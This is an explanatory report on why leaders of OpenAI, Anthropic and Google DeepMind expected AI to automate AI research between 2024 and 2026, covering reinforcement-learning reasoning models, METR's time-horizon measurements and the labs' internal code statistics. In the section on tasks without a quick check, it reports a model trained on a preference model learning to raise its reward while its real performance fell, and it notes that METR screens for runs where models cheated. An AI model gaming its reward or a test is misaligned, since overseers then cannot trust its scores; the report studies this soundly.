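# Why AI lab leaders expected automated AI research: the evidence they cited, 2024 to 2026

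## What insiders predicted and what they pointed to

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, from writing code to choosing experiments. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can then write prose and code. Between 2024 and 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, said they expected AI to take over much of this work. Some gave dates, and by September 2026 one of them was saying that the change had begun. The leaders and technical staff of these companies are insiders who see unreleased models and internal records that nobody else sees.

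Their forecasts also matter outside the companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that faster AI progress could bring the technology's benefits sooner, along with destructive capabilities, including some related to weapons of mass destruction. Human institutions might respond no faster than they do now.

### Automated research and recursive self-improvement

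Chan and colleagues apply the idea of automated AI research to anything from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to a company deploying teams of artificial researchers that carry out whole projects. Recursive self-improvement is narrower. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, use the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The successor then does the same, so each round of research produces a better model that carries out the next round.

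A lab could automate much of its research without the loop. Its models might write all the code and run all the experiments while people still chose what to study and judged the results.

Insiders do not always use the term "recursive self-improvement" this way. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic said it had not reached recursive self-improvement. Three months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Some of the difference may be real progress over the summer. But Amodei was using the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which is a matter of degree, and the June essay had already described that.

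### Six phases of the work

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. They count coding as part of design, but this report treats it as a separate phase because most of the evidence about automation concerns coding. It also adds a phase for writing up and passing on results, which OpenAI includes in its plans for an automated researcher, making six phases in total. The table uses an invented example in which a team suspects that adding worked math solutions to the training data would make the next model better at programming.

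| Phase | The work | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose which problems and ideas to pursue | Pick this idea over others that need the same chips |
| Design | Turn the idea into an experiment with a measure of success | Plan two small models, one with the extra data, and a programming test to compare them |
| Build | Write and debug the code, assemble the data | Write the program that filters the data and starts the training |
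| Run | Launch the experiment on many machines and watch for failures | Notice that one training run has stalled, and restart it |
| Analyze | Work out what the results mean and whether to trust them | Judge whether a small gain is real, or luck, or a leak of test questions into the data |
| Communicate | Write up the result and get others to act on it | Persuade the people in charge of the next large model to use the data |

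Mistakes usually show up much faster in the build phase than in the decide phase. Broken code often fails a test within minutes, but a poor choice of problem can take months to notice. It may never be noticed, because nobody runs the experiment that the team passed over. This is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions about the decide phase from numbers about the build phase.

Anthropic divides the same work into engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which covers choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. The company said its model Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals.

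### The statements, October 2024 to November 2026

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is the earliest of the main statements. It describes the good that AI might do and defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei thought such a system could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further, but he gave little argument for that timing. A system that met his definition could do AI research, though the definition doesn't single it out.

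Amodei gave his reasons in January 2025, when he wrote about the Chinese company DeepSeek and American export controls on chips. He wrote that AI better than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He cited the steady gains models had made as developers used more computing power on them, and a newer method, reinforcement learning, that taught models to reason. He also suggested that a temporary lead could become lasting, since AI systems would eventually help make smarter AI systems.

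In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he reported hearing from scientists that AI had made them two or three times as productive. He described the use of AI to speed up AI research as a larval form of recursive self-improvement, but added that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. The scientists' remarks are weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how much faster a tool has made them and the scientists Altman heard from were not a representative sample.

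In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive, Altman replied, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, that the term had become overloaded and that he would rather aim at an automated researcher and define what that meant. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Pachocki said the intern would have to handle packages of work from end to end and reliably propose follow-on experiments. The full system would take on larger projects, from forming hypotheses to writing up results, with limited human supervision. That covers nearly every phase of research, though people would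 keep some part in deciding.

These were targets, and Altman said that OpenAI might "totally fail" to meet them. He tied them to hundreds of thousands of the chips that train and run AI models, part of a planned build-out of about 30 gigawatts costing around $1.4 trillion. Money and chips on that scale are a reason to expect a serious attempt, but they give little reason to favor March 2028 over 2027 or 2031. When the target date for the intern came, OpenAI said that its agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*.

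Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said less on the subject. Chan and colleagues cite his 2025 prediction that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". He was more guarded on a panel with Amodei at Davos in January 2026, saying that coding and mathematics were easier to automate than natural science because their results are easier to check. He left open whether AI systems could improve themselves without human involvement.

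A few days later, Amodei (2026) published the boldest of the forecasts, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation. He pointed out that Anthropic's founders had helped document the scaling laws, the observation that models get predictably better at almost every measurable skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. He also wrote that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to AI. He cited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, which had found that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. He also relied on what he called an intuition, formed inside Anthropic, about the pace of progress. He saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one or two years and a very strong chance within the next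 few.

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June 2026, supported this expectation with internal figures. Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude had also improved at running experiments and, less clearly, at suggesting what to try next. Anthropic described three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI development becomes substantially automated with people still setting the direction, or AI systems build their own successors. It thought the second was likely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before, and that some observers suspected hype. That suspicion doesn't show that the figures are wrong, but it is a fair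 reason to want someone outside the company to check them.

In September, Pachocki wrote an essay about the risks of systems that their makers do not fully understand. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki expected recursive self-improvement within a few years, based on internal results. Amodei went further, writing that AI had already been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that companies should therefore slow down. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the wait absurdly short.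 Such a rule would have had little point in 2024, when a new model contributed little to building the next.

In early 2025, insiders argued mostly from public trends. By mid-2026, they were arguing from records of their own companies' work, which are more direct evidence about automated AI research but much harder for outsiders to examine.

### Three claims that run together

"AI will automate AI research" can mean that AI is speeding up the research now, that AI will soon do most of it, or that AI will then improve itself in a loop. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei moves from the present speed-up to the loop within two sentences. The claims need different evidence, and someone could consistently accept the speed-up and reject the other two.

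Showing that AI is speeding up research now requires comparing the pace of progress with and without it, and separating out other causes such as more chips and staff. Counting output is not enough, because a lab can produce more code without learning more. Five participants in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* recommended measuring the productivity gains of researchers who use AI tools instead of testing AI agents on their own. METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 comes closest to the right comparison. As Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 times (almost no speed-up) to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

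Whether AI will soon do most of the research depends on how "most" is measured. Measured in lines of code, AI has done most of the work at Anthropic for some time. Measured in researchers' hours, the answer is less clear, and hours may also be the wrong unit. One of Epoch AI's interviewees warned that the overall effect of automation could be much larger or smaller than the hours would suggest. If "most" includes the decide and analyze phases, the evidence would have to show models choosing good problems and spotting false results over long projects, without a person having framed the question first. Two of the interviewees doubted existing tests because real research relies on more open-ended tasks.

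Of these predictions, a self-reinforcing loop needs the most evidence. Suppose a lab takes twelve months to produce a new generation of model, and AI cuts this to six. If every later generation also takes six months, the lab has sped up once and then kept a steady pace. In such a loop, each generation would shorten the wait for the next, from twelve months to six, then three, then one and a half. The total would never exceed 24 months, however many generations followed, which is why the idea alarms people. Evidence for the loop would be a run of shrinking intervals between improvements of similar size, with the supply of chips held fixed or accounted for. A single doubling of pace, measured once at one company, could be either a one-time gain or the start of such a run.

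The series could break if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if there are too few chips for experiments, since faster researchers do not by themselves increase the number of chips. Chan and colleagues list limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work among the factors likely to slow progress, though they think at least some speed-up is plausible.

Anthropic argued that acceleration would compound even if Claude never acquired good judgment, because people could then spend their time setting direction, which is a single-digit percentage of the work. But if setting direction is 5% of the work and stays as slow as before, the whole can go at most twenty times faster, no matter how quickly the models do the rest. That would be a huge change, but going beyond it would require AI to improve at judgment, and Anthropic described its evidence on that as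 early and narrow.

### The three grounds

Scaling laws are part of the background to most of these forecasts. The more specific evidence is reasoning models, the length of the tasks that AI can finish, and the share of the labs' code that AI writes. Each can be judged by what somebody measured, what the result implies about AI research, and who outside the company could check it.

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to work through a problem at length before answering. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI became confident that it could scale this training when a project called RLSlow produced its first promising results in mid-2023. Such models are usually measured by their scores on problems with checkable answers. These scores show that models can get very good at work a program can mark, which includes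 much of the build phase, but scores alone do not establish whether the skill carries over to choosing problems. Outsiders can test the released models, but in 2023 they could not examine the results that convinced OpenAI.

Task length is arguably the most independent evidence, because METR measures it. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic cited a doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. The tasks are mainly software tasks, and each has a preset goal, so the time horizon is much better evidence of a model's ability to build and run things than of its ability to decide what to work on. METR can test public models without a lab's internal records, but measurement is getting harder as the models improve, according to its latest update,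 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

The share of code written by AI is the evidence closest to the labs' daily work. Amodei had been forecasting it since early 2025, and in June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic measures the share of lines merged into its production code that it can attribute to Claude. This measure covers only the build phase and counts quantity. Anthropic warned that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

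Outsiders cannot recount those lines. Anthropic acknowledged the general problem in September 2026, when it proposed a set of public metrics in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and said it planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of how such access can go. Its main conclusions were published intact, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster.

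## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and announced a stronger one, o3, that December. It published many scores for these models but very little about how it trained them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and explained how it had made it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest public account of the method that excited insiders.

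### Learning from the attempts that pass

DeepSeek started with a language model that had already been pretrained, meaning it had learned to predict text, on 14.8 trillion tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). The model could write plausible solutions to mathematics problems, but they were only sometimes right. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for US high-school students, it answered 15.6% of the questions correctly.

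Reinforcement learning builds on those occasional successes. At each training step the model received 32 questions, mostly in areas like mathematics, programming and logic, and wrote 16 attempts at each. A simple program marked every attempt. For a mathematics problem it compared the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem it compiled the code and ran it against test cases. It gave credit for a correct result and for laying out the answer in the required format, but did not assess the quality of the reasoning.

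The training algorithm then scored each attempt against the others at the same question. It subtracted the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusted the model to make attempts with positive scores more likely and the rest less likely. It also limited how much a single step could change the model and penalized drifting too far from a recent copy.

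If all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So the method needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and a lab has to keep finding harder ones as the model improves. *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists a shortage of suitable problems among the things that could stall progress.

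DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's AIME score rose to 77.9%. Its attempts grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although DeepSeek had not directly rewarded either change. The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek put R1 through further stages of training. At GPU rental prices, the reinforcement learning and data preparation for both versions cost about $294,000, compared with roughly $6 million for the pretrained model they were built on.

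### Spending more in training and in answering

A lab can use more computing power to train such a model or to run it. In training, more computing power allows more attempts at more questions, and so gives the model more successes to learn from. It also allows longer attempts. R1-Zero's scores jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, about four-fifths of the way through training.

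With more computing power at the time of answering, the model can write a longer chain of reasoning, in which it can catch a mistake and try another approach. It can also answer the same question many times and choose among the results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored 74% on the AIME with one attempt per problem. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a trained scoring system to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, scored 12%.

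If a single attempt at a problem succeeds 1% of the time, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, but this is only useful if the successful attempt can be identified. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points using a selection procedure, based partly on test cases, to choose which programs to submit. OpenAI estimated that random submissions would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection procedure, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, by relying on the contest's grader to identify the successful programs.

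OpenAI (2025) said that for o3 it had increased both training computing and answering-time reasoning by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains. Reasoning at answering time can take a lot of computing, though. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks, o3 scored 75.7% within a set budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024).

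### Why insiders saw a route to automated research

Until 2024, developers had improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining. Reinforcement learning gave them a second training stage to scale up, and they had spent very little on it so far. In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage was enough to get huge gains, and that companies were racing to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions. He thought the field was at a "crossover point" where a powerful new method could improve quickly because it was early on its scaling curve.

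In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows how little extra computing it took to scale up reinforcement learning. He supposes that it starts out using 1% as much computing as pretraining. Making it ten times larger then raises the total from 1.01 times the pretraining amount to 1.10 times, an increase of about 9%. A company could do that in a few months without waiting for a new data center.

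The o3 results looked like confirmation. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reports that the model scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which no other model had reached 10%. It also scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Its rating on the competitive programming site Codeforces was 2,727, compared with the 1,673 OpenAI had reported for o1.

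Guo and colleagues concluded that the ingredients for this kind of training were hard questions, a reliable way to verify answers and enough computing power. The models were getting better at work that can be verified, which includes much of an AI lab's daily work. A lab can check whether code compiles, whether a faster version of a program gives the same output as the old one, and whether a small training run reaches a lower error than the last. On this view, the build and run phases of AI research provide more training material, and a model that improves at them also helps produce its successor.

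I think this is a good argument for the build and run phases, with one qualification about speed.

The check on a model's answers has to be quick as well as reliable. Guo and colleagues reported that software engineering tasks took so long to evaluate that they had not used reinforcement learning on them at large scale, and R1 was not much better at them than its predecessor. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, so developers had evidently found ways around much of this problem. Experiments that take days are harder to speed up.

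### Whether progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by April 2026, using four measures that cover models from before and after the change. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It compared the curves by fitting each one to the data up to some date, checking its predictions for the next six months, then repeating this with later dates. This is a fairer test than comparing how well the curves fit data they have already seen, because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data.

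| Measure | What it covers | Break in the trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Combined score across many tests | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Length of tasks, mainly in software | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Several tests, from school contests to FrontierMath | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Writing code that learns to classify unusual data, with five submissions and no outside tools | No |

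For the three measures that sped up, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models began at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The analysis also can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because in the same few months developers began using more computing power to produce answers and training models to write out their reasoning.

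Epoch AI points out that the three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning should help most in these fields, because labs had targeted them and a program can verify the answers. The three breaks are therefore less independent than they look. They are good evidence that the method works where answers can be checked, but they provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

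A single straight line best fitted progress on WeirdML, with no detected break when reasoning models arrived. This exception is awkward for the insiders' argument because building a working classifier from unfamiliar data is closer to AI research than a mathematics contest is. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on working with so few attempts and no tools, which would fit the idea that models improve at the kinds of tasks they are trained on. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break.

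### A gain that may come only once

The faster trend might not last. In 2025 Epoch AI noted that o3 had used ten times as much computing power for reasoning training as o1, and that if such jumps continued every few months, reasoning training would catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training computing power, which was increasing about fourfold a year. A tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase a year, so growth in one of the main inputs would slow sharply.

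In November 2025, Ord made a more pessimistic version of the argument, based on how little each increase in computing improved scores. In OpenAI's charts, using 100 times more computing to answer questions raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much computing. OpenAI's chart for o3 had a similar slope.

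Ord argued that labs could accept these poor returns only because they had started with so little reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computing as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it raises the total from two units to eleven, or 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached equal computing for the two stages in July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind, and that there might be another jump or two before further gains required large increases in total computing.

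Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that this slope rests on a few points read off company charts. Labs had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was cheap, and better algorithms and training tasks have probably improved the returns since. The reply also addressed Ord's worry that longer reasoning would make capable models permanently expensive to run. An OpenAI model from April 2025 used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath. One from that December used about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. This matters for automated research because running the AI researchers would take chips that their experiments also need.

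Ord's budget argument is hard to avoid, because spending on reinforcement learning cannot keep growing tenfold every few months once it makes up most of the cost of training. The slope and the date of any slowdown are much less certain. In June 2026 Anthropic was still citing a time horizon that doubled about every four months. Even if the gain comes only once, it could be large enough to matter. Insiders' expectations depend on it making models good enough to start finding the next improvement themselves, and the trend lines cannot show whether it will.

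### Choosing a direction has no quick check

No simple program can mark answers in general conversation, so DeepSeek trained a second model to predict which responses people would prefer and used its predictions as the reward. With too much of this training, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. The model had learned to raise its score without getting better, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek limited the preference-based training to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. Guo and colleagues described extending their method to tasks without a reliable check as an open challenge.

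Choosing a research direction is one of these tasks, because it can take months to see that a choice was poor. It also offers few examples to learn from. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million graded attempts, while a lab makes perhaps a few dozen of its largest research decisions in a year.

As a partial substitute, a lab can test many ideas on small models and reward the choices that work, although some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Developers can also turn more kinds of work into checkable tasks, and Epoch AI believes that much of the effort since o3 has gone into new domains. Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to tasks that can't be checked.

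The early evidence on whether these gains carry over to other tasks is mixed. One stage of reasoning training raised an intermediate version of R1 from 59% to 74% on the AIME, a maths exam, while its score rose by six points on one test of general helpfulness and fell by four on another. OpenAI found that people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks. However, outside experts judged that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, and was particularly strong in programming, consulting and coming up with ideas. This suggests some carry-over, though OpenAI ran the comparison, and ideas that impress experts may still fail when tried.

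### Open problems and machine-checked proofs

The strongest evidence for the method since then has come from mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI had written the full result in Lean, a programming language for stating and checking proofs. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and another of the seven.

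Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, assumptions and established results. Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that people still need to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. That is far less work than reading the Riemann proof, which is about 17 million lines long. The day after the announcement, two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland posted his own verification files a day later.

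This is much better evidence than an exam score. Guo and colleagues admitted that their filters could not catch reworded test questions in the training data, so some older scores may partly reflect memory. There was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to memorize. Anyone with enough computing power can also run the check, so outsiders don't have to trust the company. The results support the R1 paper's prediction that this kind of training could eventually solve any task a verifier can evaluate well, however hard people find it. The proof of this famous open problem came little more than two years after o1's scores on a high-school contest. The proofs don't show how much of this progress came from reinforcement learning and how much from larger models or longer searches.

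These results are less informative about research judgment. Riemann posed the problem in 1859, and mathematicians already agreed that it was worth solving. Alpöge also described steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Hours before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about the progress he and Alpöge had made on that problem. Their work built on a program that two other mathematicians had started, so people had already found at least one promising approach.

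Still, a long proof requires many choices about which idea to try next, and most of them can't be evaluated until much later. A model that contributes a crucial step to such a proof has some of the judgment that research needs. Skeptics were wrong to expect reasoning models to be good only at short, familiar exercises.

But AI research has nothing like Lean. Mathematicians built Lean's library over years, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how each addition makes later proofs easier to write. Checking steps can't settle whether a new training method will work in a model ten times larger. Somebody has to train the model, and only a few companies have the chips to train the largest models or repeat the results.

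## The length of tasks that AI can complete

A single success, such as proving a famous conjecture, doesn't show how much ordinary work a model can finish without help or how often it will fail. A lab that wants AI to take over its research needs to know both. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced. Models were quickly reaching the top score on each new test, and researchers had no common scale for comparing results on different tests. The paper used the time humans take to do a task as that scale.

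### Timing people, then testing models

METR starts with tasks that a program can score, and in 2025 it had 170. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person less than a minute, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 covered software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and took people from a minute to about 30 hours. The remaining seven were machine learning engineering problems designed to take an expert eight hours. One task that takes about an hour is to work out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips.

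METR then hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and times them after asking them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task is two hours long. The 2025 study used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. When METR can't get a usable time for a task, it relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this was the case for 29% of the tasks in the larger set that METR was using by 2026.

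Next, METR gives the model software for running commands and editing files, and sets it to work on each task about six times. Each run counts as a pass or a failure. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results, using this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is a falling S-shape when plotted against the logarithm of t. Lengthening a task from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from ten hours to twenty. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the passes and failures, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large group of similar ones.

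Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 1. Its chance of success is 80% on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If β were 0.5, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes. In 2025, METR found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

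METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes two common misreadings. One is that a model with a two-hour horizon works for two hours. The two hours is how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The other is that the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

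Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern in the full data. If each run were an independent draw from METR's curve, a model's repeated runs at a task would all end the same way about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time. The curve alone can't show whether a model failed by chance or because it can't do the task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes the same point about the risk of going wrong at each moment of a long task, which repeated runs can reveal but the curve can't. The distinction matters because a lab can rerun a task that failed by chance, provided it can recognize a success, but more attempts don't help with a task the model can't do.

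### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning it could complete about half of tasks that take skilled people that long. The longest horizon of any model had been doubling about every seven months for six years, though they noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

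Some forecasts then proved too low and others too high. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for task length at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. Growth had sped up, but Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for a much bigger jump, to about eight hours by that month, as labs scaled up reinforcement learning. The newly released GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours.

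In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, underestimated how quickly AI would progress. The best model METR had measured could do tasks of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast 24 to allow for a faster recent pace. A few weeks later, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

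The table gives some of METR's main results. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers who developed the method.

| Date of METR's result | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4 hours 50 minutes |
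| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new tasks | Up to 27 hours |

The length of tasks that the best model could complete rose from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months, which is about five doublings, or one every four months. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about six hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed both its tasks and its curve-fitting during that period. In January 2026, it raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

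Even 31 long tasks soon proved too few. When a model solves nearly every task in the set, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% is close to or beyond that of the longest tasks, so METR has to infer it from the shape of the curve. For Opus 4.6, Cotra reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

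### The update of 20 November 2026

METR responded with new tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them. The optimization tasks involved improving something a program can measure, such as the speed of code.

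METR also tested models on tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs, and its employees considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and they did this less well than people.

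The evaluation task is probably the closest thing in METR's work to the decide and design phases of AI research, because it requires working out what is worth measuring and building a test that a model can't pass by accident. METR's own researchers do this work, so they are well qualified to judge the results.

A design rated "not useful" could be hopeless or could have nearly worked. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the result is better read as a measure of what models could do at the time than as a lasting limit. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

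The 27-hour figure applies only to the tasks with checkable answers. METR's separate results on judgment are weaker and can't be converted into hours.

### Extending the trend to a month of work

Amodei and Anthropic cited METR's time horizons when they argued that automated AI research was near. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the outside forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, called the measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, wrote that it was many people's introduction to the case that AI would be a big deal.

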